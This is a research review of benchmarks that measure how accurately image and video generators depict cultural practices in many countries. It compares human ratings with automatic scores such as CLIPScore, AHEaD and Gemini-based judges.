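Raters gave less than full marks 44% of the time. In 68% of these cases they objected to something stated, and in 49% to something unstated. The two figures overlap, and both are shares of the failures, so they don't mean that models miss 68% of what a prompt asks for. Converted to shares of all ratings, they look like this:

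| Rater's verdict | Out of 100 ratings |
|---|---|
| Nothing missing | 56 |
| Only something stated was wrong or missing | 22 |
| Only something unstated was wrong or missing | 14 |
| Both | 8 |

In about 30% of ratings, raters found fault with something stated, and in about 22%, with something unstated. These figures count a mark of 0.5 as a failure, so many of the pictures were partly right.

OpenAI's GPT-Image did best, with an average match of 0.85, followed by Imagen 3 (0.79), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (0.66) and FLUX (0.63). GPT-Image's failures were split about evenly between elements stated in the prompt and unstated ones, while stated elements made up the largest share of failures for the two open models. As generators get better at following prompts, a growing share of the remaining errors may involve unstated elements. A longer prompt can fix some of these errors, but only if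 the user knows what is missing.

In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two-thirds of the comments concerned something stated in the prompt. In Japan and Iran, only about a third did, and most raters there complained that rituals, clothing or local settings were missing.

Imagen 3 refused 290 of the prompts, mainly because of a policy against depicting children. Nayak and colleagues therefore compared the four models only on prompts for which all of them had produced images. The comparison is probably less informative about family customs than about other practices, because many family customs involve children. One of the Indian prompts, for example, describes grandchildren touching their grandfather's feet.

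### Named activities in 16 countries

That prompt describes the gesture in plain words, so a generator can draw it without knowing what Indians call it. Prompts in CULTIVate, the benchmark that Malakouti and colleagues presented at the 2026 ICLR conference, give only the activity and the country, which is much closer to asking for *fahombo*.

The 576 activities fall into nine categories. Dances, games, greetings, religious practices and celebrations have several entries per country. The games include kabaddi in India, ayoayo in Nigeria and pétanque in France. Eating and concerts vary only by setting, such as eating at home or in a restaurant, and each country has one wedding and one funeral. GPT-4o collected the activities from Cultural Atlas and Wikipedia.

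Three open models each made ten pictures per prompt, and three proprietary models each made only one because of the cost. The 576 prompts therefore produced $576 \times (3 \times 10 + 3) = 19{,}008$ pictures. The Global North group consists of the United States, Spain, Italy, Germany and France. The Global South group consists of the other eleven countries, including China, Iran, Nepal and Brazil.

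To score the pictures, language models first listed the elements expected in a picture of each activity under five headings: background, clothing, objects, interaction and spatial layout. Alignment is the share of these elements that appeared in a picture. Hallucination is the share of a picture's elements that matched nothing on the list.

| Model | Alignment, North | Alignment, South | Hallucination, North | Hallucination, South |
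|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| DALL·E 3 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

All six models scored 4 to 6 percentage points higher on alignment for the Global North than for the Global South, and they exaggerated less for the North. The alignment gap is modest, and smaller than the difference between models. Gemini scored higher on the Global South than Stable Diffusion or FLUX did on the Global North. It also tied with DALL·E 3 for the highest exaggeration scores, so it overdid the stereotypical elements even though it included more of the expected ones.

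The lists of expected elements include alternatives that rarely appear together, so an alignment of 0.40 doesn't mean that 60% of the picture is wrong. For example, a family in Iran may eat at a table or on the floor around a cloth called a *sofreh*, but one picture is unlikely to show both. Ten pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 together covered about 64% of the expected elements for the Global North and 58% for the Global South. An element counted as a hallucination may also be a harmless detail missing from the list.

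Eating and concerts were most often among a country's three best categories, and celebrations were most often among its three worst. This fits the idea that models do worst on distinctive practices. A concert has a stage, lights and a crowd almost anywhere, while Nowruz, the Iranian new year, has its own objects and customs. But a ranking of categories doesn't show how large the difference is, and even eating, one of the easier categories, produced caricatures. Pictures of meals in Spain showed too many giant paella pans, and those in South Africa were too often set in townships.

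The method also gives the action little weight, because alignment averages the five headings equally. Suppose a picture of the Nias stone jump contains 40% of the expected elements under every heading. If the young man is standing on the stone instead of leaping over it, the interaction score might fall to zero, but the total would drop only from 0.40 to 0.32. CULTIVate is therefore better evidence about the whole scene than about whether the people in it are doing the right thing.

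### Where people and the automatic scores disagree

China ranked with the United States and Germany near the top of the automatic scores under all five headings, while India, Nigeria and South Africa were mostly in the lower half. Nigeria and South Africa did better on interaction, and India on spatial layout.

Malakouti and colleagues also asked people in eleven of the countries to rate pictures of their own country's activities from 1 to 5:

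| Country | Faithfulness | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.96 | 2.19 |
| Brazil | 3.61 | 2.27 |
| Nigeria | 3.53 | 1.97 |
| India | 3.27 | 2.38 |
| Germany | 3.25 | 2.25 |
| France | 3.09 | 2.63 |
| Spain | 3.03 | 2.25 |
| China | 2.95 | 2.66 |
| Mexico | 2.91 | 2.41 |
| Turkey | 2.79 | 2.40 |
| Iran | 2.52 | 3.03 |

China ranks eighth here and Nigeria third. Chinese raters found the pictures more exaggerated than raters from any other country except Iran. Chinese raters were also among the least satisfied in CultDiff, and China did poorly in the ratings that Rege and colleagues collected for CuRe.

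One possible reason is that the language models and the image generators learned the same stock image of China from the web. Red lanterns and pagoda-style roofs were among the most exaggerated elements in pictures of Chinese celebrations. A lantern can match the list of expected elements even when a Chinese viewer finds it overdone. Raters in some countries may also be stricter. Nayak and colleagues noticed that raters in Asian countries tended to give lower marks on several criteria, including image quality, which has little to do with culture. The two sets of scores also don't cover all the same pictures, because people rated only pictures from the three open models, for one or two activities per category.

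China's high automatic score supports the view that the amount of training data matters more than whether a country is Western, but the human ratings don't, and they should probably count for more in judging accuracy.

Faithfulness ratings averaged 3.28 for the Global North and 3.04 for the Global South, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Much of this gap comes from the United States. Without it, and with each remaining country counted equally, the averages are 3.12 and 3.08. This calculation is rough because only two people rated each picture, but it suggests that the models may do better on the United States in particular, more than on the Global North as a whole.

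Malakouti and colleagues acknowledge that the language models that wrote the lists, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, may be biased towards Western societies. People in seven countries checked the lists for the study and marked 90% of the entries as correct. Iran had the lowest figure, 85%, but Nigeria, India and Brazil were slightly above the United States and France. Wrong entries are therefore unlikely to explain the overall gap. The lists could still favour the proprietary image models, since these come from the same companies as the language models.

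The agreement among the six models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all six scores depend on the same lists and the same 16 countries. For the proprietary models, each country's score is based on about 36 pictures, and its funeral score on only one.

### People from 206 countries cooking, jogging and drinking coffee

Generators can also add cultural elements that nobody requested. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (Alsudais, 2025) used five activities that people do in much the same way almost everywhere. DALL·E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview (Nano Banana Pro) each made one picture per activity for 206 nationalities, for a total of 2,060 pictures. The prompts named the country but did not specify clothes.

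At least one person wore traditional dress in 28.4% of the pictures. The share was 31.1% for DALL·E 3 and 25.7% for the newer Gemini model. By region, the share was 70.4% for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% for South Asia. Of Gemini's 21 pictures of couples from the Middle East and North Africa cooking at home, 19 included traditional dress. The share was also high for low-income countries, at 53.3%, though traditional dress was linked less strongly to income than to region.

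Traditional dress isn't necessarily an error, since many people in the Gulf states would wear it to a coffee shop. Alsudais had no figures for how often people in each country wear it. The "traditional" label was also broad. It included clothes typical of a neighbouring country and, in the football pictures, clothes worn only by spectators.

Impractical clothing is stronger evidence of a mistake. In 15.9% of the jogging and football pictures, at least one participant wore something unsuitable for running, such as a long robe or a suit. The rate was 13.6% for DALL·E 3 and 18.2% for Gemini. The difference could be due to chance, but Gemini, the newer model, was clearly not much better.

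Alsudais generated only one picture for each combination of country, activity and model, but repeated the football prompt for one badly affected country five times with each model. Nine of those ten pictures again showed clothing that was both traditional and impractical.

Alsudais also checked whether the language model that rewrites DALL·E 3's prompts had inserted the word "traditional". The table compares this with the clothing in the pictures from both models, in per cent:

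| Activity | Pictures with traditional dress | Rewritten prompts with "traditional" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking at home | 44.7 | 88.5 |
| Drinking coffee | 42.5 | 31.5 |
| Playing football | 23.3 | 4.3 |
| Jogging | 19.4 | 10.1 |
| Working on a laptop | 12.1 | 1.0 |

Prompt rewriting probably contributed to the traditional dress in DALL·E 3's pictures. The rewritten prompt contained the word "traditional" for 50.3% of the pictures with traditional dress, compared with 16.6% of those without it. In one case, the original prompt asked only for a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking, and the rewritten prompt put them in "traditional Saudi Arabian attire".

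But the comparison overstates the word's effect. In a cooking prompt, "traditional" may describe the dish, and cooking scenes had both the most insertions and the most traditional dress. Part of the difference between 50.3% and 16.6% would therefore appear even if the word had no influence on clothing. The word also can't explain most of the traditional dress in the football pictures, because the language model hardly ever inserted it in those prompts. The image generators evidently associate some countries with traditional dress even when the prompt doesn't contain the word.

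Automatic scoring did not reveal the problem. CLIP, the similar model ALIGN, and the vision-language model GPT-4.1 mini scored how well each picture matched its prompt. All three gave higher average scores to pictures with traditional dress. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, gave those pictures an average of 80.0 out of 100, compared with 74.4 for pictures without it. All three models also gave higher average scores to pictures with impractical sportswear.

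When Alsudais removed the country from the text, leaving only "a group of people jogging", the preference for traditional dress reversed in ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini. CLIP's results were inconsistent. Traditional dress probably scored higher when the country was named because a robe makes a picture look more like that country, even if it makes the jogging less plausible. The effects were mostly small to moderate, but a developer who used such a score to choose the best of several pictures would tend to choose those showing traditional dress.

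### Models released in 2026

None of these rating studies includes a model released in 2026, and general image quality has risen sharply since. For *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated 18 image generators from 1 to 10. GPT Image 2 averaged 9.10 and Nano Banana 2 averaged 8.71. GPT Image 1, one of the stronger models in CULTIVate, averaged 5.25, and the original Qwen-Image averaged 2.70. The newer models also followed prompts much better. GPT Image 2 scored 8.96 for prompt following, compared with 5.48 for GPT Image 1.

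Current models would therefore probably make fewer of the literal errors that Nayak and colleagues counted, but it is less clear that they would make fewer cultural ones. The best available comparison is Nano Banana Pro, which scored 8.63 in *Qwen-Image-Bench*, not far behind GPT Image 2. In Alsudais's test, the same model showed people in traditional dress only somewhat less often than DALL·E 3, from 2023, and was no better at showing people dressed for sport.

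Results for objects suggest that image generators get an object's parts and materials right before they get right how people use it. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, GPT-Image-1 was the newest of five models and produced the most acceptable pictures. Most of the other models repeatedly left out basic parts of the mridangam, a South Indian drum, such as the black disc on its drumhead and the long straps along its body. GPT-Image-1 usually got these right. It also gave saris the right colour and material, but sometimes failed to show the pleats and drape, which reflect how people wear the cloth and so are closer to a practice than to an object.

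Two studies published in 2026 are relevant, but neither measures how often image generators depict cultural practices incorrectly. Lyu and colleagues analysed more than 5,600 pictures from each of GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, but they assessed the social values the pictures conveyed, not whether practices were depicted correctly. In *Going PLACES* (2026), participants deliberately looked for failures. A prompt for Onam, the harvest festival of Kerala, produced people mourning a death, and one for Sarhul, a spring festival of eastern India, produced the wrong clothes. Because the participants were looking for errors, these cases don't show how often a model gets a festival wrong. The reports came from Karnataka and Punjab, outside the regions where the two festivals are mainly celebrated, so the errors were plain enough for people from other parts of the country to notice.

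## Test results for video

In August 2026 Han and colleagues published CultureVidBench, the video test that includes the Chinese tea ceremony and the Ethiopian shoulder greeting.

### How CultureVidBench works

The 12 countries represent eight cultural regions defined by the World Values Survey. The researchers collected 828 objects and customs from Cultural Atlas and Wikipedia in 14 categories, such as food, greetings, games and weddings. A language model drafted the prompts, and two people checked and revised them. Of the final 1,000 prompts, 272 cover material culture, 386 cover social practices and performances, and 342 cover rituals and ceremonies.

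Every prompt contains an action, even if its subject is an object. The prompt for Dutch cheese, for example, describes a market vendor slicing large wheels of it. Ritual prompts tend to include more action, such as a couple at an Indian wedding sitting by a sacred fire and putting offerings into the flames. The average prompt is about 13 words long, so the model has to supply most of the details.

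Seven models each made one clip of five or six seconds per prompt, for a total of 7,000 clips. For the human ratings, Han and colleagues randomly chose one prompt for each combination of country and heading, which gave $12 \times 14 = 168$ prompts and 1,176 clips. Three people from each country rated the 98 clips about their own country.

The raters gave marks from 1 to 5. Cultural alignment measures whether the clip shows the named object or custom correctly, and cultural consistency whether it avoids elements from other cultures. Other marks cover the participants, the action, visible text, sound, realism and visual quality. The published scores run from 0 to 1. Some are below 0.2, so a mark of 1 apparently counts as 0:

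$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{mark} - 1}{4}$$

### How people rated the clips

| Model | Cultural alignment | Cultural consistency | Participants | Action | Visible text | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 0.766 | 0.754 | 0.808 | 0.730 | 0.430 | 0.781 |
| HappyHorse 1.0 | 0.742 | 0.757 | 0.802 | 0.753 | 0.434 | 0.808 |
| Kling 3.0 | 0.701 | 0.703 | 0.768 | 0.709 | 0.264 | 0.769 |
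| Wan 2.2 | 0.485 | 0.499 | 0.579 | 0.489 | 0.170 | 0.644 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.475 | 0.509 | 0.584 | 0.511 | 0.102 | 0.607 |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | 0.403 | 0.464 | 0.545 | 0.466 | 0.178 | 0.491 |
| LTX-2.3 | 0.359 | 0.385 | 0.489 | 0.408 | 0.177 | 0.638 |

Veo scored 0.766 for cultural alignment, which corresponds to an average mark of about 4.1, where 4 means the object or custom is mostly correct. LTX-2.3 scored 0.359, or about 2.4, between "clearly incorrect" and "partially recognizable". For action, Veo scored 0.730 and LTX-2.3 scored 0.408.

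The three proprietary models, at the top of the table, beat the four open ones on every measure. The order of those three is less certain. If the scores of individual clips typically differ from the average by 0.3, which is only a guess, the standard error of a model's average is $0.3/\sqrt{168} \approx 0.02$. With an error that size, chance could easily explain Veo's lead over HappyHorse in cultural alignment, but not the gap between Kling and Wan.

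Raters found LTX-2.3's clips about as good-looking as Wan's, but gave them much lower marks for cultural alignment.

The test does not include ByteDance's Seedance models, which have improved markedly on fast movement.

### What went wrong in the clips

In the tea ceremony clips, HappyHorse showed the tea being served in a suitable wedding setting, with correct writing. Veo and Kling got the serving roughly right but not the writing. The four open models made mistakes in the steps of the ceremony and added foreign details, such as Western wedding clothes.

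For a prompt about two people playing shogi, HunyuanVideo showed a game that looked like chess. HappyHorse showed shogi, but with incorrect characters on the pieces. This error matters because shogi pieces are nearly all the same shape, and players tell them apart by the characters.

None of the models correctly depicted the Ethiopian way of making the sign of the cross, in which people pinch their fingers together. They also depicted *eskista*, an Ethiopian dance with rapid shoulder shaking, poorly. Most of the clips showed Ethiopian performers in a plausible setting, but the dance was generic. The failure on the sign of the cross suggests that fast movement is not the only difficulty, since people can make this small gesture slowly.

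Models also depicted some objects incorrectly. Several, including HunyuanVideo, produced something like Christmas decorations when prompted for decorations for Hari Raya, a major Malaysian festival. Han and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate errors, so the examples don't show how common each error is.

### How much of the problem is the action

Han and colleagues conclude that current models follow prompts well but often miss cultural details. The human ratings support this only weakly for the strongest models. Veo's marks for participants and action, which measure prompt following, average 0.769, only slightly above its average of 0.760 for cultural alignment and consistency.

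Scores for participants also raise the average for prompt following, since "two players" or "a bride and groom" is fairly easy to depict. Veo scored slightly lower for action alone than for cultural alignment, while HappyHorse and Kling scored about 0.01 higher. The models evidently have trouble depicting actions as well as costumes and props.

The similar scores partly reflect the design of the test. When the prompt names a dance or a gesture, the marks for cultural alignment and action measure much the same thing. The two marks can differ more when the prompt names an object. In one clip, a woman put *pelmeni*, Russian meat dumplings, on a plate. Raters gave the action full marks but the dumplings only 2.3 out of 5, because they were large crescents instead of small and round.

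The action mark also doesn't distinguish between a wrong action and a clumsy one. A 3 means the clip shows the right action with errors in its physics, timing or logic. Video models make such errors in familiar sports too, so some of the lost marks may have nothing to do with culture. The benchmark has no culturally neutral prompts to measure how many.

Visible text accounts for much of the gap that Han and colleagues report between prompt following and cultural understanding. Their combined cultural score includes alignment, consistency, text and sound. Using Veo's overall averages, it is

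$$\frac{0.766 + 0.754 + 0.430 + 0.703}{4} = 0.663$$

The combined score is 0.106 below Veo's score for prompt following. Without the text, the combined score would be 0.741 and the gap only 0.028, so text accounts for about three-quarters of the gap.

Every model rendered text badly, even in English. Banners in the American Christmas clips were often misspelled or unreadable, though "Merry Christmas" must be common in the training data. A low text score therefore often reflects a general weakness in rendering text, although wrong characters on a shogi piece are also a cultural error.

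### Objects, practices and rituals

The models got their highest combined human scores on material culture, especially architecture, clothing and food. They scored lower on social practices and rituals, but Han and colleagues don't say which of the two was worse.

This order fits the idea that objects are easier to depict than actions, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the scores include sound only under headings where it matters, such as dancing, weddings and funerals. All three proprietary models scored lower for sound than for cultural alignment, so unsuitable music could explain part of the lower scores for performances and rituals. The human ratings also cover only 12 prompts per heading.

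*CultureScore* (Rani, Dai and colleagues, 2026) scores the action and the setting separately. It adapts 981 of the prompts that Nayak and colleagues used for still images. A language model wrote yes-or-no questions about each scene, and a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, answered them for clips from three video generators. The score is the percentage of questions for which Qwen3-VL judged the clip faithful.

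The main results come from expanded prompts that describe the people, behaviour and setting in more detail:

| Model | People's appearance | Behaviour | Setting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 51.3 | about 50 | 69.3 | 56.8 |
| LTX-2 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 62.1 | 51.4 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 41.9 | 52.1 | 59.0 | 51.0 |

All three models did best on the setting. Only Wan 2.2 did worst on behaviour, although Rani and colleagues call behaviour the most challenging part. For the other two, behaviour was easier than people's appearance, which includes their clothes.

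The difficulty of the behaviour also depends on the practice. These are averages for greetings and religious practices, with each of the ten countries counted equally:

| | Wan 2.2, behaviour | Wan 2.2, setting | LTX-2, behaviour | LTX-2, setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings | 61.5 | 72.0 | 62.9 | 65.2 |
| Religion | 41.8 | 63.5 | 34.2 | 59.2 |

Wan scored about 9 points lower on setting for religion than for greetings, and LTX-2 scored about 6 points lower. On behaviour, Wan scored about 20 points lower and LTX-2 about 29. The models could apparently produce a temple or church fairly well but had much more trouble with what people do there. This is the best numerical evidence in either test that a clip can show a good setting and the wrong action.

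The size of the difference is uncertain because some of the questions about behaviour were poor. One asked whether an Indian woman leading a business meeting made open-palmed gestures that started from her elbows. When people from nine of the countries checked a sample, they considered 69.0% of the behaviour questions relevant, compared with 84.2% of the setting questions. In Japan, the figure for behaviour was only 44.4%. The questions about religious practices may also have been stricter than those about greetings.

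### Where people and automatic judges disagree

The automatic scores in *CultureScore* put Wan 2.2 first and Veo last, but human raters put Veo first. Forty-five people, five from each of nine countries, ranked clips from the three models by cultural faithfulness, giving Veo an average rank of 1.66, Wan 1.94 and LTX-2 2.39. Human raters in CultureVidBench put the same model families in the same order, though that study tested a later version of LTX.

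Rani and colleagues ran only about a tenth of the prompts through Veo because of the cost. The difference of 0.4 points between Veo and LTX-2 is too small to mean anything, especially with so few Veo clips. Wan's lead of almost six points over Veo is harder to attribute to the small sample. The agreement between two separate groups of people is better evidence that Veo is the most culturally accurate of the three.

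The behaviour scores alone put the models in the same order as the human rankings. With only three models, this would happen by chance one time in six. Across individual ratings, the correlation between the behaviour score and people's judgments was 0.25, which is weak but higher than for appearance or setting. This is slim evidence that viewers pay particular attention to what people do, though the idea is plausible.

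Rani and colleagues also report that VideoScore, an automatic measure of general video quality, rated LTX-2 above the other two models. They describe an inverse relationship between visual quality and cultural faithfulness. But in CultureVidBench's human ratings, the proprietary models scored higher on both. VideoScore may be a poor measure of the visual quality that people see.

Han and colleagues tested several automatic judges against their human raters. The strongest overall was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can process a whole clip with its sound. For each prompt, it first identified what the clip should show, then described what it did show, and only then gave a mark. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human marks, and the last column shows how well people agreed with one another:

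| Rating | ViCLIP | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural alignment | 0.158 | 0.629 | 0.689 |
| Cultural consistency | – | 0.614 | 0.672 |
| Action | 0.325 | 0.492 | 0.566 |
| Visible text | – | 0.702 | 0.694 |
| Sound | – | 0.431 | 0.583 |
| Realism | – | 0.441 | 0.535 |

Gemini's agreement with people came fairly close to people's agreement with each other. ViCLIP, which only measures the similarity between a clip and its prompt, did much worse. Asking Gemini to identify the target first made little difference, since its correlation for cultural alignment was already 0.616 without that step. GPT-5.4 reached 0.644 for cultural alignment from 16 still frames, so an automatic judge may be able to rate it fairly well without following the movement. People agreed less about the action than about cultural alignment, which limits how closely any judge can match their ratings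 of the action.

Gemini's scores correlated highly with people's but were more lenient. Its cultural alignment scores were higher than theirs for all seven models, by 0.14 on average. Veo, for example, got 0.915 from Gemini and 0.766 from people. Gemini's scores alone would make the best models seem to have nearly solved the problem. It gave all three proprietary models at least 0.99 for participants, while people gave them between 0.77 and 0.81.

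### Comparisons between countries

CultureVidBench compares countries using scores from Gemini. The video generators did best on high-resource cultures such as that of the United States, and worst on Ethiopia, Malaysia and Nigeria. Scores for these three countries dropped more for the open models, but the proprietary ones also did visibly worse.

Scores for prompt following and visual quality varied much less between countries. This makes the result more believable, because a general fault in the Ethiopian or Malaysian clips would have lowered those scores too.

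The agreement between Gemini and people can't confirm the country ranking, however. Han and colleagues calculated the correlation $\rho_c$ separately for each country $c$ and then averaged the results:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{c=1}^{12} \rho_c$$

They did this because raters in different countries may use the scale differently. But the method also hides any bias Gemini has towards certain countries. If Gemini added 0.20 to every American score and 0.05 to every Ethiopian one, the United States would gain 0.15 relative to Ethiopia, but the order of the clips within each country would stay the same, and so would every correlation.

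Gemini may also lack the knowledge that the video models lack. If it lacks information about how Ethiopians hold their fingers when they cross themselves, it may mark a wrong gesture as correct, and the real gap would be larger than the measured one. It could also mark a correct detail as wrong because it is unfamiliar, which would exaggerate the gap.

Human ratings can't easily settle the question either, because each country's raters saw only 14 clips per model and may have been stricter or more lenient than raters elsewhere. Still, the low human ratings for *eskista* indicate that at least some of the Ethiopian failures are real.

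The automatic scores in *CultureScore* also suggest that video generators do poorly on an African country. South Africa had the lowest overall score of the ten countries for both Wan 2.2 (48.5) and LTX-2 (39.4). China and Japan had the highest scores for both models, ahead of Germany and Canada, so the results don't show a simple bias toward Western countries. As with still images, China's high automatic score may not reflect what Chinese viewers think of the videos.

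Rani and colleagues also removed the country from prompts about distinctive practices, so that one, for example, mentioned only women greeting people with a namaste. LTX-2's scores were 6.3 points lower on average than with the original short prompts, and Veo's were 4.7 points lower. They report a drop of 23 to 36 points for LTX-2, depending on what the questions covered, but this overstates how much the country name helps, because they compared these clips with ones from expanded prompts that also included detailed descriptions.

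### Hungarian heritage, Romanian dances and Bharatanatyam

A study of Hungarian heritage by Iványi-Bitter, Bacsi and Szakács, in the *Homogenised Heritage* issue of the Hungarian design journal *Disegno*, mentions text-to-video in its title but did not test any videos. Evaluators rated still pictures of buildings, artworks and traditional dress from four image generators on a scale from 1 to 7. The 87 Hungarian pictures averaged 4.22 for technical quality but 1.92 for cultural fit.

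These figures may be unreliable. The same article gives the four generators' average cultural fit for Hungary as 2.49 to 2.78, which is hard to reconcile with an overall average of 1.92. Agreement among the raters was also low, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.20 and 0.29. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually want at least 0.67 for firm conclusions.

Iványi-Bitter and colleagues argue that a video has to keep an embroidery pattern stable while the cloth moves with the body, and show how people handle tools and carry out a ritual. They therefore propose checking whether cultural details stay the same throughout a clip, and they outline a way to build a video generator for Hungary, Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. They expect small errors in still pictures to become more serious in video, but their ratings don't test this.

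Tests of specific dances are also limited. *When Cultures Move* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) included Romanian dances such as the *hora*, but it tested only one video model and scored sampled frames automatically, which reveals little about the steps. *Generating Key Postures of Bharatanatyam Adavus with Pose Estimation* (2026) covers an Indian classical dance with strict rules for posture. Its generators produced still postures as a basis for later videos of *adavus*, the dance's basic units of movement. Checking body position helped keep the postures within the rules, but the generators still had trouble with the facial expressions and eye movements essential to the dance's storytelling.

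## Automatic scoring of cultural accuracy

Malakouti and colleagues collected only 796 human annotations for the thousands of pictures in CULTIVate. Raters had to come from the country shown and explain in writing what was wrong with a picture, which makes the ratings slow and expensive to collect. An automatic score can cover every picture, but it is useful only if it ranks the pictures roughly as people from the culture would.

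### Image-text alignment scores

An image-text alignment score measures how well a picture matches a text, usually the prompt. CLIPScore, one of the most widely used, relies on CLIP, which developers also use to filter training data. *Are metrics measuring what they should?* (2022) explains that CLIP has one encoder for pictures and another for text, both trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. Training adjusted the encoders to produce similar lists of numbers for a picture and its own caption, and different lists for a picture and another picture's caption.

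If $v$ is the list for the picture and $c$ the list for the prompt, the score is

$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \times \max\big(\cos(c, v),\, 0\big)$$

*CLIPScore* (2021) multiplies the cosine by 2.5 only to make the scores easier to read, by spreading them more evenly between 0 and 1. It also sets negative cosines to zero as a precaution, though none occurred in the test collections.

Suppose the picture of the "elephant ant man" game with elephants in it has a cosine of 0.32 with the prompt, and a correct picture of two outstretched hands has 0.26. These invented figures would give scores of 0.80 and 0.65. The wrong picture can score higher because CLIP's training data probably contained very few captions that name the game, so CLIP's encoding of the prompt mostly reflects the separate words. An elephant brings the picture closer to one of those words, while a raised thumb does not. The formula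 also has no penalty for things that don't belong in the picture.

Stereotypes can raise the score in the same way. If captions with the word "Indonesia" often accompany pictures of batik, adding batik to a picture raises its score for any prompt that names the country. Malakouti and colleagues found that alignment scores tended to rise with exaggeration, while people's ratings of faithfulness fell. The higher scores that Alsudais reported for joggers in traditional dress are probably another example.

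Other alignment scores are computed differently but also measure a picture only against its prompt. VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the prompt describes. ImageReward and PickScore come from models trained on people's preferences between pictures, and those people were not necessarily familiar with the culture shown.

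### How AHEaD scores a picture

CULTIVate scores pictures automatically with AHEaD, a method that compares each picture with a list of expected elements. The name stands for alignment, hallucination, exaggeration and diversity. Diversity measures variety across several pictures and is not part of the combined score.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash write the list without being given any pictures. Each model proposes up to ten elements under each of the five headings, such as objects or interaction. GPT-4o then merges the duplicates and removes entries it classifies as wrong. Next, a vision-language model, usually InternVL3, lists what the generated picture contains under the same headings, without grading it.

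A small language model then compares every expected element $j$ with every observed element $i$ and gives each pair a similarity $s_{ij}$. Two elements match if their similarity is above a threshold $\tau$. With InternVL3, $\tau$ is 0.52. When the researchers ran the same comparison on real photographs, only a quarter of the similarities were above this value. For example, "players facing each other" and "children standing close together" might have a similarity of 0.61 and count as a match. If "elephant" has a similarity of at most 0.30 with everything on the list, it has no match.

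Let $R$ be the set of expected elements and $P$ the set of observed ones. Alignment $A$ is the matched share of $R$, and hallucination $H$ is the unmatched share of $P$:

$$A = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j \in R} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_i s_{ij} > \tau\Big], \qquad H = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j s_{ij} \le \tau\Big]$$

The bracket counts as 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. The program calculates both shares for each heading and averages them.

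Exaggeration uses a separate list of stereotypes for the country, such as batik clothing or giant flags, which a language model also writes. For each stereotype $d$, VQAScore measures how strongly it appears in the generated picture, $f(I, d)$, and in real photographs of the activity, where the average is $\bar f(d)$. The score for one picture is the largest excess over the real photographs:

$$E = \max_d \Big[\max\big(0,\; f(I,d) - \bar f(d)\big)\Big]$$

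If there are several pictures, their scores are averaged. The combined score gives the three parts equal weight:

$$F = \frac{A + (1 - H) + (1 - E)}{3}$$

Take a picture with 4 of 10 expected elements, so $A = 0.4$. InternVL3 lists 12 elements in it, 6 of which match nothing, so $H = 0.5$. Batik scores 0.65 in the picture and 0.55 in the real photographs, and no other stereotype exceeds its average by more, so $E = 0.1$. The combined score is

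$$F = \frac{0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9}{3} = 0.6$$

The matching step may miss errors in actions. The expected element "young man leaping over a stone" shares most of its meaning with "young man standing on a stone", so the two phrases could easily pass the threshold, and the program might then count a failed stone jump as a correct one. A stricter threshold would catch more of these cases, but it would also reject correct matches that are worded differently.

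The exaggeration term in AHEaD also depends on alignment scores. It is measured with VQAScore, and its baseline comes from real photographs, the five with the highest CLIPScore among 20 search results for each prompt. If CLIPScore is higher for photographs full of stereotypes, the baseline is too high and AHEaD underestimates exaggeration.

### Agreement with human ratings

Malakouti and colleagues compared the scores with ratings from people in 11 countries. The table gives Spearman correlations with how faithful those people found each picture:

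| Score | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| ImageReward | -0.08 |
| CuRe | 0.10 |
| VQAScore | 0.14 |
| PickScore | 0.15 |
| InternVL3 as judge | 0.20 |
| AHEaD with InternVL3, alignment only | 0.41 |
| AHEaD with InternVL3, combined score | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.48 |
| Another person | 0.58 |

CLIPScore's correlation was close to zero. The result for CuRe covers only its comparison of pictures with text, with the category left out, so it provides little evidence about the rest of that benchmark.

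With InternVL3, AHEaD's correlation is much higher (0.47) than that of the model used as a judge and asked for a mark from 1 to 5 (0.20). The paper reports this as 27% higher, but 0.27 is the difference between the two correlations, and the percentage increase is 135%.

GPT-4o, a stronger model, does equally well without AHEaD. It reached 0.48 when it answered the same question as the human raters, and the difference of 0.01 is too small to be meaningful in a study of this size. GPT-4o also wrote and edited part of the lists that AHEaD uses. AHEaD's main advantage over direct scoring is that it shows which elements are missing or out of place, so a developer can check the result or use it to edit the picture.

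The two penalties improve the alignment score slightly, raising its correlation from 0.41 to 0.44 with hallucination and to 0.47 with exaggeration as well. People don't agree much about exaggeration, and the correlation between their ratings is only 0.34. AHEaD's exaggeration score had a correlation of 0.29 with those ratings. Asking another vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, to rate exaggeration directly gave 0.34, but Malakouti and colleagues preferred a score they could trace to particular stereotypes.

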